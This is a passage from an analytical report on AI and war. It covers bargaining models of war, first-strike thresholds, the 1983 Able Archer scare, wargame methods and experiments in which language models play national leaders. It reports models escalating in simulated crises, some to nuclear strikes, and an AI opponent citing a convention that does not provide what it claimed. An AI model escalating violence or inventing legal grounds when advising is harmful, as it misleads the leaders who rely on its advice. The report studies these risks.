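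A secret planning tool could have the same effect as Japan's secret intelligence. Suppose both governments put the rival's chance of taking the island at 0.5. The owner's software then finds a way to run supplies through a blockade, which cuts that chance to 0.25. The owner can't reveal the plan without letting the rival block it, so the rival still demands at least 40. But the owner now expects 75 − 10 = 65 from fighting and will concede no more than 35, so the bargaining range has disappeared even though the owner's forecast has become more accurate.

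Governments can also go to war when they agree on the odds, because neither knows how much the other is willing to suffer. Suppose both put the rival's chance of winning at 0.5, and the rival does not know whether the owner counts the harm from a war as 10 or 40. The owner will concede up to 60 in the first case and up to 90 in the second. The rival can therefore be sure of getting 60, or it can demand 90 and get either 90 or a war worth 40 to it. If the two cases are equally likely, demanding 90 yields 65 on average, so a rational rival demands 90 and accepts an even chance of war.

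If the rival has software that correctly identifies a reluctant or a determined owner nine times out of ten, it will demand 90 only when the software reports reluctance, and the chance of war falls from 50 per cent to 5 per cent. But if the rival initially believed there was only a 30 per cent chance that the owner was reluctant, it would have demanded 60 without the software and avoided war. With the software, it demands 90 whenever the software reports reluctance, and the chance of war rises from zero to about 7 per cent. The software therefore makes war less likely when a government would otherwise have taken the risk, but more likely when it would have played safe. Pruet and colleagues likewise warn that a clearer view of the situation can encourage adventurism by making leaders confident of victory.

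There may also be a limit to how well anyone can forecast wars that begin this way. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that the conditions Fearon identified are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular dispute ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If so, better forecasts could make wars rarer without making those that still occur easier to predict.

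### Attacking before it is too late

A war can start even when both governments know everything relevant. Suppose the rival's chance of taking the island is 0.3 this year and will be 0.8 next year, when its new planning system and the forces to use it are ready. If the owner fights now, it expects 70 − 10 = 60. If it waits, the rival will be able to demand 90, leaving the owner with 10. Both would be better off with a lasting agreement that gave the owner 70, because the rival expects only 20 from a war this year. But the rival will have no reason to keep that agreement once it is stronger, and no court can enforce it.

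This is preventive war. Fearon stresses that the declining side fights because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. He calls the underlying difficulty a commitment problem, and Powell (2006) suggests that such problems may explain what theories based on secrets and bluffs cannot.

How suddenly the balance shifts makes a great difference. In Fearon's longer version of the model, the two states divide the prize again every year. The rising state's chance of winning is p₁ now and p₂ from next year on. The declining state does better by attacking now if

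δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here δ is how much next year's gains count compared with this year's, and c is the declining state's cost of war, measured in years of holding the whole prize. Take δ = 0.9. If the rising state's chance of winning goes from 0.5 to 0.55, the left side is negative and the declining state never gains by attacking, however small c is. If the chance goes to 0.58, the declining state gains by attacking unless c is more than about two years. If it goes to 0.6, that limit rises to four years. The limit stays at four for larger shifts, because the formula stops applying once the rising state can demand the whole prize. When the declining state would gain by attacking, the rising state can't prevent war through concessions, because even conceding the whole prize this year would not make up for all the years afterwards.

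Pruet and his co-authors make the same distinction for AI. A country that is permanently behind loses more by attacking than by waiting if AI's benefits arrive gradually, but it has a stronger reason to cripple the leader's AI first if they arrive abruptly. The leader's actual prospects matter less here than what the other side believes about them. A government that fears a few months' lead would be decisive may act on that fear even if it is mistaken.

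Better foresight could make a preventive war by a declining state either less or more likely. A forecast could show a nervous government that its decline will be smaller or slower than it feared. But a government that doesn't see its decline coming has no reason to start a preventive war, and an accurate forecast of a steep decline could give it a reason.

Fearon thinks preventive motives have mattered more in history than fear of a first strike. He cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who held that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon also describes how a rising state could avert such a war by giving away some of its new strength, as states did in earlier centuries by compensating one another with territory. Software is easy to copy, so a government could in theory preserve the balance by sharing its planning tools, but the recipient would have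 trouble telling whether it had received the best version.

### The fear of being struck first

In preventive war, leaders fear what will happen over years. In a crisis they may fear what will happen tonight. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational opponents could talk themselves into a war because each feared what the other feared. The following made-up figures show what one side loses, depending on what both do:

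| | Other side waits | Other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 0 | −100 |
| **Strike** | −20 | −60 |

Waiting is best if the other side also waits. Even a successful first strike leads to a loss of 20, because some enemy missiles survive and hit back. Let q be the probability that the other side is about to strike. The expected loss is then 100q from waiting and 20(1 − q) + 60q, or 20 + 40q, from striking. Striking has the smaller expected loss when q exceeds 1/3.

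Suppose better planning software lets a side find more of the enemy's missiles and time its strikes so that hardly any survive. If striking first now brings a loss of only 5, its average loss becomes 5 + 55q, and the threshold falls to 1/9. Leaders can now justify an attack on a weaker suspicion than before, even though nobody has become more aggressive.

The economist Daniel Ellsberg, then at the RAND Corporation, named this threshold the "critical risk". *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg 1960) leaves out the case in which both sides strike, in effect assuming that a side which decides to strike always gets in first. His formula gives a threshold of 1/5 for the values in the table and 1/20 with the better software. The true danger is closer to his figures if leaders trust their software to warn them of an attack before it starts.

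The same software can also raise the threshold. If a staff uses it to disperse ships, hide launchers and keep communications working, the loss from being struck first might fall from 100 to 70. With the other original figures unchanged, striking first is the better choice only when q exceeds 2/3. If the software improves both attack and defence by these amounts, the threshold returns to 1/3.

Ellsberg wanted the United States to make its forces harder to destroy without making them much better at striking first. Missiles on submarines did this. Unprotected missiles at fixed sites in Europe were easy for the Soviet Union to destroy in a surprise attack, but dangerous to it if the United States fired first. An AI planning system is harder to judge than a missile site because an outsider cannot see whether the staff uses it to hide its own launchers or to find the enemy's.

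The most worrying use of AI would be tracking the weapons a country relies on for retaliation. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI that could reliably locate missile submarines or mobile launchers would undermine confidence in retaliation and increase the temptation to strike first. AI does not seem close to doing this against large arsenals. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”?*, think AI is unlikely to make a disarming strike possible in the foreseeable future but may leave leaders unsure whether their forces would survive one. In the table, this uncertainty is enough to do harm because it raises what a leader expects to lose by waiting.

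Fearon reports Powell's argument that fear does not spiral in this way between rational opponents. Fearon himself thinks that two states that would each attack only if they expected the other to attack should be able to resolve the matter by talking. Even in July 1914, when European leaders thought the advantages of striking first were very large, those advantages did not become a concern until late in the crisis. The same leaders had lived at peace with the same weapons before it.

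This is a good objection if both leaders are calm and well informed, because each then has good reason to expect the other to wait. But Ellsberg points out that some risk remains because leaders miscalculate, circumstances change suddenly, and subordinates may act without orders. Any of these, or a false alarm, can start the fear. The thresholds then determine how afraid the two sides can become before one attacks.

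Fearon adds that an advantage in striking first can also make a negotiation fail. In the island example, with war costs of 10 each and even odds, any settlement that gives the rival between 40 and 60 will hold if neither side gains by attacking first. If attacking first raises either side's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6, each side will attack unless it gets at least 50. Only an even split will then hold, and diplomats would have to find it exactly.

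### RYAN and the war scare of 1983

The Soviet Union had a computer-aided system, VRYAN, for judging such dangers. It was part of a larger effort, usually called RYAN, that Yuri Andropov announced to KGB officers in May 1981, when he headed the agency. KGB and military intelligence officers abroad were to look for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. They counted lit windows in government buildings at night, tracked the movements of senior officials and watched for blood drives.

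Much of what the public knows comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain. By his account, he and his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. They reported the signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them, and Moscow treated the reports as confirmation.

The computer model worked on a longer timescale. According to the 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, it scored Soviet strength against a fixed American score of 100. Soviet experts considered 60 reasonably safe and anything below 40 dangerously weak, and by 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. RYAN therefore combined both fears that Fearon and Schelling analysed. The falling score suggested that delay favoured the United States, while officers abroad searched for evidence of an imminent attack.

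Relations between the Soviet Union and NATO were very bad by autumn 1983. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard, and NATO was about to station new American missiles in Europe. From 7 to 11 November, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. That year's exercise included a new message format and periods of radio silence. The Soviet Union put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert, and Gordievsky said that Moscow sent its officers abroad an urgent but mistaken report that American bases were on alert.

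Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe, noticed the Soviet activity and advised against raising the American alert level. The exercise ended and the Soviet forces stood down. The advisory board thought Perroots had made the right decision with little information. He might have made a worse one if he had known more about the Soviet preparations.

Historians still dispute how near war came. The board concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put relations "on a hair trigger", and Nate Jones, who helped get its report declassified, also argues the danger was real. In 1984, American intelligence had judged that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. Simon Miles, who worked in the archives of the former Eastern bloc, argued in 2020 that the Soviets understood that Able Archer was an exercise. He also argued that much of RYAN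 was still under construction at the time.

There is good evidence that the Soviets took unusual precautions, but only weak evidence that anyone in Moscow was close to ordering an attack. Even on the sceptical account, RYAN was badly designed, because it collected signs of an attack without giving equal weight to signs that none was coming. A modern system could have compared Able Archer with earlier years' exercises and shown that they had all ended peacefully. It would also have detected that the 1983 exercise was different, and whether that calmed or alarmed its users would have depended on how they had set it up.

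### Does AI leave leaders less time?

Six weeks before Able Archer, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a computer warning of incoming American missiles and judged it to be false. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer use his case in a June 2025 paper for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. They argue that AI can raise the risk of nuclear war even when it is not part of nuclear weapons systems. A decision-support system could speed up a conventional conflict, give leaders less time to think and present a doubtful conclusion as a clear one.

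Conventional and nuclear forces also depend on some of the same equipment. American early-warning satellites, for example, detect both conventional and nuclear attacks. Planning software that ranks targets by their value in a conventional war might well recommend disabling such a satellite, and the satellite's owner might conclude that a nuclear attack was next.

Chernavskikh and Palayer expect the risk to differ between countries. Russia and the United States keep some missiles ready to launch within minutes of an attack warning. China and India have typically stored most warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which gives them more time to discover a mistake. Small arsenals such as Pakistan's and North Korea's are easier to destroy, so these countries have more to fear from an opponent's better planning.

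Their paper describes ways things could go wrong but does not measure how likely they are. *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024) shows how the steps might follow one another in a fictional war over Taiwan in 2030. A Taiwanese patrol boat sinks a Chinese robotic vessel at 6.30 one morning. Within an hour, an American advisory system has recommended a show of force and a bomber has flown through the strait. A Chinese system treats the flight and a rise in American communications as signs of an attack, and recommends striking first at bases such as Guam. At 7.55 the American system recommends a limited nuclear response.

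Johnson offers the story as an illustration, not a prediction. It follows Schelling's logic closely, since each system treats the other side's precautions as preparations for an attack. But it assumes that leaders on both sides accept one drastic recommendation after another from hastily tested software. The Israeli officers in Shereshevsky's experiments were less willing to approve strikes on a machine's advice than on a human's.

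AI could also give leaders more time. Suppose missiles will land in 25 minutes and analysts need 12 minutes to check whether the warning is real. If software does the checking in two minutes, the leader has 23 minutes to decide instead of 13. Shanahan, a retired American general, accepts that better early warning could be stabilising, although he expects the risks to outweigh the benefits if AI greatly speeds up nuclear decisions. The extra minutes help only if leaders use them to think. They are lost if the armed forces use the faster analysis to justify a faster response, or if the enemy's attack arrives that much sooner.

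Several nuclear powers have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on this in November 2024. The promise does not cover the advice those humans act on. Shanahan points out that leaders may not know that AI has shaped the intelligence they receive. Erskine and Miller add that the 18 US intelligence organisations may each build their own AI systems and send the president conflicting assessments during a crisis. Such disagreement would take up time, but it might also stop a president from acting on one system's mistake.

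### The stability–instability paradox

If neither of two nuclear powers could survive a war between them, both have an overwhelming reason to avoid one. In 1961 the political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that this can make smaller conflicts more likely, an idea known as the stability–instability paradox. Each side feels free to harass the other's ships or seize a reef because it trusts the other not to respond with nuclear war.

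Johnson distinguishes two readings of the stability-instability paradox. On the usual one, which he calls the red-line model, fear of nuclear war limits the violence, so small conflicts carry a negligible risk of becoming nuclear. On the brinkmanship model, which he prefers, the risk never disappears, and states exploit it to put pressure on each other. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling describes the brink of war as a curved slope rather than the edge of a cliff, and nobody on it knows exactly how likely the next step is to make both sides slip. A government that would never deliberately start a nuclear war can still take that risk and wait for its opponent to back down.

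Better forecasts could warn leaders when the risk of disaster is about to rise sharply, but they may not make a crisis safer if leaders respond by taking more risks. Johnson repeats the political scientist Robert Jervis's argument that better brakes would not make a game of chicken safer, because the drivers would go faster to frighten each other as much as before. For example, a confrontation with a 1 per cent weekly risk of disaster has a total risk of about 10 per cent after ten weeks. If better crisis management halves the weekly risk and the governments therefore hold out for twenty weeks, the total risk is still about 10 per cent.

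Leaders may also trust a reassuring forecast too much. Suppose the rival values harassing the island's convoys at 10 and a nuclear war at −10,000. Harassment is then worthwhile only if the chance that it leads to nuclear war is below 1 in 1,000. The rival would therefore go ahead if it trusted a forecast of 1 in 2,000, but not if it trusted one of 1 in 500. There have been far too few crises between nuclear powers for anyone to know which forecast is right, however good the software's record on other questions.

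Johnson's preference for the brinkmanship model is reasonable as a warning, but his fictional scenarios cannot show that the model is correct, because he wrote them so that the conflict escalates. He also notes that most studies of the paradox rely on two rivalries, between the United States and the Soviet Union and between India and Pakistan.

### The CSIS crisis games

For CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, researchers tried to test some of these ideas by running two crisis exercises in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players advised Green State, a nuclear power whose ally, Orange State, was in a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple State. The researchers randomly assigned the players to two groups. One group received an intelligence estimate of how far Purple used AI in its armed forces and government. The other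 knew that Purple had such AI but not how Purple used it. Their briefings were otherwise identical.

The crisis grew worse over three rounds. In the first, a dispute, players chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. In the second, Purple bombed an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing four Green advisers. In the third, Purple attacked widely with conventional weapons, hit Green's early-warning radars and threatened to use nuclear weapons. The players did not know that the researchers had scripted Purple to escalate whatever Green did.

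Players who knew about Purple's AI and players who did not showed no significant difference in the kinds of response they chose, how forceful their first responses were, or which parts of Purple's military network they attacked. Both groups also gave similar ratings, on a scale from 1 to 6, of how likely their military responses were to lead to nuclear escalation. The only significant difference came in the last round, when players who knew about the AI chose limited strikes and the others chose stronger conventional attacks, which they defended as escalating in order to de-escalate.

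The CSIS games are too limited to support its conclusion that the balance of AI capabilities had no observable effect on strategy and that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it. They compared crises in which players knew about a rival's AI with crises in which they did not, but included no crisis without AI and none in which one side had much better AI. CSIS calls for further games with such comparisons. The games also introduced AI through the intelligence briefing, so they did not test how players behave when they get advice from software.

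The experiment was also small. With about 15 players in each group, it could reliably detect only very large differences, of roughly one standard deviation, and could easily have missed smaller effects on perceived risk. The one positive finding could be due to chance. CSIS reports six main comparisons, and even if AI knowledge affected none of them, there would be about a one in four chance that at least one would look significant.

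The players' discussions are more informative than the statistics. Some worried that if they attacked Purple's communications, its software would be working from old information and might give its leaders worse advice. Players who knew about Purple's AI discussed confusing the systems that advised its leaders to try to slow the crisis, but did not want to bomb the data centres behind them, which are often near power and telecommunications networks that civilians depend on.

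Others doubted that software would mistake extra surveillance flights for the start of a war, since it would have learned from past data that such flights are common and wars are rare. GPT-4o failed to predict escalation in any of 120 cases, which fits that expectation. An adviser like that would raise few false alarms, but on the morning Purple attacked, it would also have given Green a forecast that war was unlikely.

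## What can wargames show, and what changes when AI takes part?

CSIS's two crisis games could not settle how AI affects a crisis, but wargames have other uses. Some teach, and others explore a problem nobody has faced before, usually in one or two sessions. A growing number are short games repeated many times to test a hypothesis. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) draws roughly these distinctions. Much of the argument about AI in wargames arises because people use one kind of game to support claims that need another.

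### What each type of game can establish

A teaching game gives officers practice. An officer who has played a convoy captain six times will probably recognise sooner that a coastguard ship is about to block the way. Who won hardly matters, but officers can still learn the wrong lesson. If the simulated coastguard always gives way, they will learn to push through.

An exploratory game reveals possibilities, such as the inspection zone that nobody had planned for. One game can reveal such a gap in a plan, but it cannot show how likely the rival is to declare a zone. Panda and Reddie stress that players' reasons are as valuable as their moves, which is why organisers question the players afterwards.

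Designers have to simplify a game to test a hypothesis. *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) describes experimental games that change one thing at a time, such as whether players have AI advice, and are repeated often enough to trace its effect. Even then, the number of games is usually small. If a staff plays the convoy scenario ten times and the rival never opens fire, the true rate at which the rival would open fire in such games could still be as high as 26 per cent.

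League and Dawson (2026), who work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, complain in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that most of the games they have reviewed in this category lack adequate statistics or control groups. They also point out that games push players towards action more than real life does. Repeating a game doesn't remove that push or correct the designers' assumptions. *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* (Gentile, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) concludes that designers must explain their assumptions clearly if people are to draw the right lessons.

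### Results that sponsors did not want

In early May 1942, Japanese commanders met aboard the battleship *Yamato* to rehearse their attack on Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific. By the usual account, the officer playing the Americans sent land-based bombers against the Japanese carriers, and an umpire rolled dice and scored nine hits, enough to sink the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome, who was running the game, cut the hits to three. His change saved the *Akagi*, and the *Kaga* reappeared in a later game, but American aircraft destroyed both ships in the real battle that June.

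Ugaki had some grounds for overruling the dice. Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) points out that in the real battle, bombers from Midway dropped dozens of bombs on the carriers and all of them missed. Dive bombers did the damage. The only witness to the ruling, the pilot Fuchida Mitsuo, got other facts about the battle wrong. Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-006-1* gives a different version, in which the officer playing the Americans did what their admiral later did and the umpire ruled it impossible. But even if Ugaki was right about the bombers, he could have corrected the dice and still asked what would happen to his plan if other aircraft got through.

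Proud Prophet, an American wargame played in 1983, had more effect on its sponsors. According to War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, several hundred people played around the clock for twelve days, with Thomas Schelling in charge of the umpires. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General John Vessey, secretly made the American decisions through stand-ins. When Soviet forces began breaking through in Germany, Weinberger ordered the use of small nuclear artillery shells. American planners had assumed that the Soviets would then accept a ceasefire. Instead, the team playing the Soviets fired back, both sides moved to larger weapons, and the game ended in general nuclear war with half a billion dead.

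After the game, Weinberger and Vessey discarded several ideas, including using nuclear weapons early and launching on warning of an attack. That was a reasonable use of a single game. Americans played the Soviet leaders, so the game could not establish what the real ones would do, but it showed that the plan depended on a ceasefire that well-informed people playing the other side saw no reason to accept. The official report is still heavily redacted, so this account depends largely on a few participants and a journalist.

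Millennium Challenge 2002 was a $250 million exercise meant to test a new American concept, "rapid decisive operations", in a simulated Gulf war set in 2007. Paul Van Riper, a Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red, the enemy side. His report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), stayed secret until 2024, when the Pentagon released part of it eleven years after a researcher had requested it (National Security Archive, 2024).

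Van Riper struck first, for much the reason Schelling would have predicted. The American side, Blue, had announced a policy of pre-emption and sent Red an ultimatum that expired on 27 July. When a second group of amphibious ships entered the Gulf that morning, Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming and hit the fleet with ships, aircraft and missiles. A retired naval officer who assessed the damage counted major warships and amphibious ships among the losses. The exercise's control staff ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships, and chose that number so that Blue could carry on.

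Play then resumed under growing constraints. From 29 July the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and sent orders directly to Red's forces. Control had Red switch on air-defence radars so that Blue could find and bomb them. When Blue found that it was too weak to take four disputed islands, control scripted a surrender on two of them.

Van Riper had a stake in the dispute, but he quotes the controllers' own messages. In one, about the radars Red was to switch on, they added "this may be overkill". The controllers also faced a real difficulty, since the simulation had to keep pace with live manoeuvres. It is sensible to restore sunken ships so that thousands of people can finish their training, but Blue's later victory should not be counted as evidence for the concept, because Blue was no longer fighting an enemy who could win.

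A game therefore helps only if its sponsors are prepared to accept the result, though they don't have to accept every individual outcome within it. In Millennium Challenge, an expert found that a software fault had stopped Blue's missiles from shooting down air-launched missiles. He recalculated the losses without any hits from air-launched missiles, which saved one cruiser. The correction was legitimate because his reason for it did not depend on who was winning.

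American naval games between the world wars are the usual example of successful wargaming. *Midway to Milliseconds* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, credits them with teaching officers that carriers could operate independently of battleships and with steering the navy away from an unworkable plan to rush across the Pacific. These lessons influenced doctrine, but the games that opened with a raid on Pearl Harbor did not.

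### AI as writer, umpire and adviser

Writing scenarios is the least disputed use of AI in wargames. Between rounds, organisers have to turn each team's orders into a new situation, with new intelligence reports and answers to players' questions. Panda and Reddie, who are sceptical about AI players, think language models could greatly speed up this work and check scenarios for contradictions beforehand. The US Army War College uses them to build scenarios for its students, according to War Room (2026). Magnuson (2026) reports that NATO has used AI on a small scale to help organise a major exercise. The danger is that a model asked for an island crisis will produce a familiar blockade scenario, leaving players without practice in less predictable situations.

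When people and AI first played together in the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's trial, the centre found that the software was good at teaching the rules but less reliable at applying them to adjudicate play. Researchers who use language models to grade other AI systems have similar trouble, and *Thumb on the scale* (2026) proposes that they borrow the methods of wargame umpires.

An AI umpire would also make it easier to discard an unwelcome result, as Ugaki did. He had to overrule his umpire in front of other officers, whereas a sponsor with software can rerun an attack in private until it produces the result they want. Organisers can guard against this by fixing the rules and the number of runs in advance and keeping every result.

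AI can also advise the players. *Multidomain Operations Wargame Supported by Generative AI*, from the Mountain Warfare Centre of Excellence, describes a mountain-warfare game in Slovenia in September 2025 where officers explored how language models could support their decisions. If every player has an AI adviser, nobody can tell what difference it made. Rautenbach's method would test the effect of the advice directly by giving the adviser to only some of the teams.

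### An AI-run Russia in the Arctic

AI opponents are starting to enter military training. In *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education*, Garinet and Murphy (2026) want officer schools to use them because they can adapt during play. In *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*, Harper (2026) describes a planned contest between US service members and an AI-controlled enemy, with simulated drone swarms and carrier groups. An AI opponent can provide good practice without resembling any real country, but planners who want to know how Russia would respond need one that resembles Russia.

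*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe 2026) describes a wargame that George Mason University's National Security Institute ran in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and other senior officers from twelve NATO countries faced a Russia run by an off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT, which Wolfe calls ChatGPT 4.0. In the scenario, Russia anchors a drilling platform under naval escort in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. In each of five turns, the officers had thirty minutes to agree on a response, and the model answered with a single national decision.

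The organisers told the model how much weight to give each Russian institution. Putin's regime had the largest weight, and the defence ministry, the foreign ministry and two intelligence services had smaller ones. An escalation penalty averaged the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. During play, the defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1 if NATO used force, and the foreign ministry's rose by the same amount if diplomatic protests grew.

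The model kept up a coherent campaign. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coastguard ships to block the way, complained to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, released staged footage of the boarding and began underwater operations that Russia could deny. Some officers wanted to keep pressing, while others feared losing the public argument. Attachés and outside experts on Russia recognised this style of pressure just short of open conflict.

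They also found the model too sensible. It never made a nuclear threat or tried to settle matters privately between heads of state, and its operations never suffered from bad logistics or false reports from subordinates. Some of its moves had no clear purpose, such as proposing a UN conference on the Arctic environment. It cited a maritime safety convention as the basis for a "Scientific Safety Zone" until the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention does not provide for one. It also offered Poland better terms on liquefied gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland.

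The organisers' instructions explain part of this. They penalised escalation, so the model's restraint reveals little about Russia or AI. Wolfe acknowledges this, and also that weight adjustments of 0.1 were too small to change the model's behaviour. Suppose that blocking the Norwegians scores 3 points more overall than firing on them, but the defence ministry rates firing 3 points above blocking. Each 0.1 increase in the ministry's weight narrows the gap by only 0.3 points, so it would take more than ten increases to change the decision.

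Wolfe suggests larger shifts, such as Russia becoming much more willing to take risks after a humiliation. That would make the model less predictable, but the organisers would have to decide what counts as humiliating and how angry it makes Putin. The model's behaviour would then be based on their theory of Putin, so the game could not test whether that theory was right.

Wolfe claims that the model forced the kind of hard choices a human red team would produce. This is plausible but untested, because no human team played Russia for comparison. The judges already had expectations about how Russia behaves, and such expectations had misled the French and German governments in early 2022. The evidence is good enough to justify using a model like this to find the issues on which allies will quarrel, but not to forecast Russia's next move.

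### Are games without people evidence about people?

Software that can play one side of a wargame can play every side, and the US Air Force intends to use it both ways, Losey reported. In Kenneth Payne's simulated crises, language models playing nuclear powers often escalated. Panda and Reddie, responding to headlines about those simulations, call it a category error to treat such games as evidence about human crises. No two countries have ever fought each other with nuclear weapons, so researchers use wargames to study how experienced people decide under pressure. Those people bring their careers, habits and fears to the game, and if models replace them, researchers learn about the models instead.

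The warning is sound, but "category error" is too strong. Researchers can measure how closely a model's choices match people's, and the model trained by Marcel Binz and his colleagues predicted human choices well in simple psychology experiments. Nobody has shown that a model can do this for cabinets in a crisis, which would be much harder. Cohen (2026) argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that even a model that mirrored human decisions in a game would not capture how odd people are.

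League and Dawson agree that all-AI games reveal more about models than about people, but they reply that the decision-makers are changing. If people working with AI will handle future crises, researchers also need to understand what the AI recommends, and wargames should be a way of studying decision-makers of any kind. They add that a state gains an advantage by knowing what its own software and its rival's tend to recommend. The island's owner would like to know what a model recommends to the rival's admiral about an escorted convoy, but it would have to guess which model he uses and what secret data that model has.

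This is a good reason to study machine behaviour, but it supports games with mixed teams of people and AI more than games without people. Suppose the admiral's software recommends opening fire in 40 per cent of simulated encounters, and admirals follow that advice one time in ten. The advice then leads to shooting in 4 per cent of encounters, but an all-AI game can measure only how often the software recommends shooting.

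All-AI games can also suggest possibilities for people to examine, and Panda and Reddie's objection does not apply to this use. If a model playing the rival finds an unexpected way to block the harbour, the staff can check whether it would work, even if no person would have thought of it. Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), by a wargame designer, describes running a scenario thousands of times with different starting conditions before people play it. The players can then spend their time on the situations that look most worrying.

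A model will find few new ideas if it is only repeating history. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. They propose starting with an accurate historical scenario and changing it a little more each time, to find when a model starts responding to the situation instead of reciting history.

### A thousand runs of one model

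Cheap repetition is the main attraction of all-AI games, and it can mislead. Some differences between runs are random, because a model asked the same question twice may answer differently. These errors cancel out as the runs accumulate. A bias pushes every run in the same direction, so it does not cancel. If a single run has variance σ², the expected squared error of an average over n runs is

bias² + σ²/n

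Suppose real captains like the rival's would open fire in 20 per cent of confrontations, but a model playing them does so in 50 per cent, a bias of 30 percentage points.

| Runs of the model | Typical random error (points) | Typical total error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 34 |
| 100 | 5 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 30 |

After a thousand runs, the staff would report that the rival opens fire 50 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of 3 points, but that estimate would be off by 30 points. League and Dawson compare this to a butcher who weighs a steak a hundred times with his thumb on the scale and gets a very precise wrong answer. Ten games with unbiased human players would have a typical error of only 13 points.

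Human players' biases differ from person to person, so some of the error averages out over enough players. A thousand copies of one model largely share the same biases, so adding copies does little to reduce the error they cause. Using models from several companies helps to the extent that their biases differ, but the models learn from much of the same text, so some of the bias is probably common to all of them.

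Wargames with a biased AI model can still show how its decisions differ between scenarios. If the model opens fire in 50 per cent of games against an escorted convoy and 30 per cent against small boats, the 20-point difference may be about right even though both figures are too high. This works only if the bias is the same in both cases, and it may well differ if the training data contained a great deal about naval blockades and almost nothing about small boats. The model must also stay the same throughout, and commercial suppliers update theirs. A laboratory can avoid updates by running a fixed model on its own computers, but that may not be the model commanders use.

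Measuring the bias requires comparing the model with something outside it. League and Dawson suggest games with a known mathematical solution, historical crises and the play of human experts. They admit that none of these fully solves the problem. A model's training data may include the outcome of a historical crisis, and human experts have no experience of nuclear war.

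## Do AI models escalate in simulated crises?

Language models playing national leaders have started nuclear wars in some simulated crises, but in others they have almost never chosen the most forceful option. Headlines have mostly been about the wars. If the models tend to escalate whatever the situation, a government should be wary of asking one for advice about a blockade. But the design of the games may have caused the escalation, in which case the results mainly show that people need to be careful about how they set up and instruct these systems. Some of the experiments happened to use the same models, so the games can be compared.

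### The first experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models in a game between eight fictional nations lasting 14 simulated days. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, and in each game a single model played all eight nations. Each day, a nation could send messages and take up to three of 27 possible actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Some games began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no crisis.

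All five models escalated to some degree, often suddenly, and most did so even when the game began quietly. Nations built up arms in response to each other, and in rare cases one launched nuclear weapons. But no people played the game, so it could not show whether human leaders would have been more careful.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human experts in a wargame. In a simulated crisis, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised an American president whose aircraft carriers had met a crowd of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The teams first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then killed Chinese sailors by mistake, and the teams had to plan what to do next. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game by simulating whole teams, with players based on the ages and careers of the first 107 experts.

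GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models matched the experts less closely. The experiment gave mixed results on whether models are more aggressive than experts, though some later work cites it as showing that they are. In the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the new weapon pick targets. The second move showed no clear pattern, and the game had no nuclear options.

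The simulated teams were also unrealistic. Their players hardly ever argued, and describing all of them as pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to what the team did. If a staff asks a model to act out the rival's cabinet, every member may express the same opinion.

### A nuclear crisis between three models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the experiment behind most of the recent headlines. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. In each of the 21 games, the models led two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning over 329 turns.

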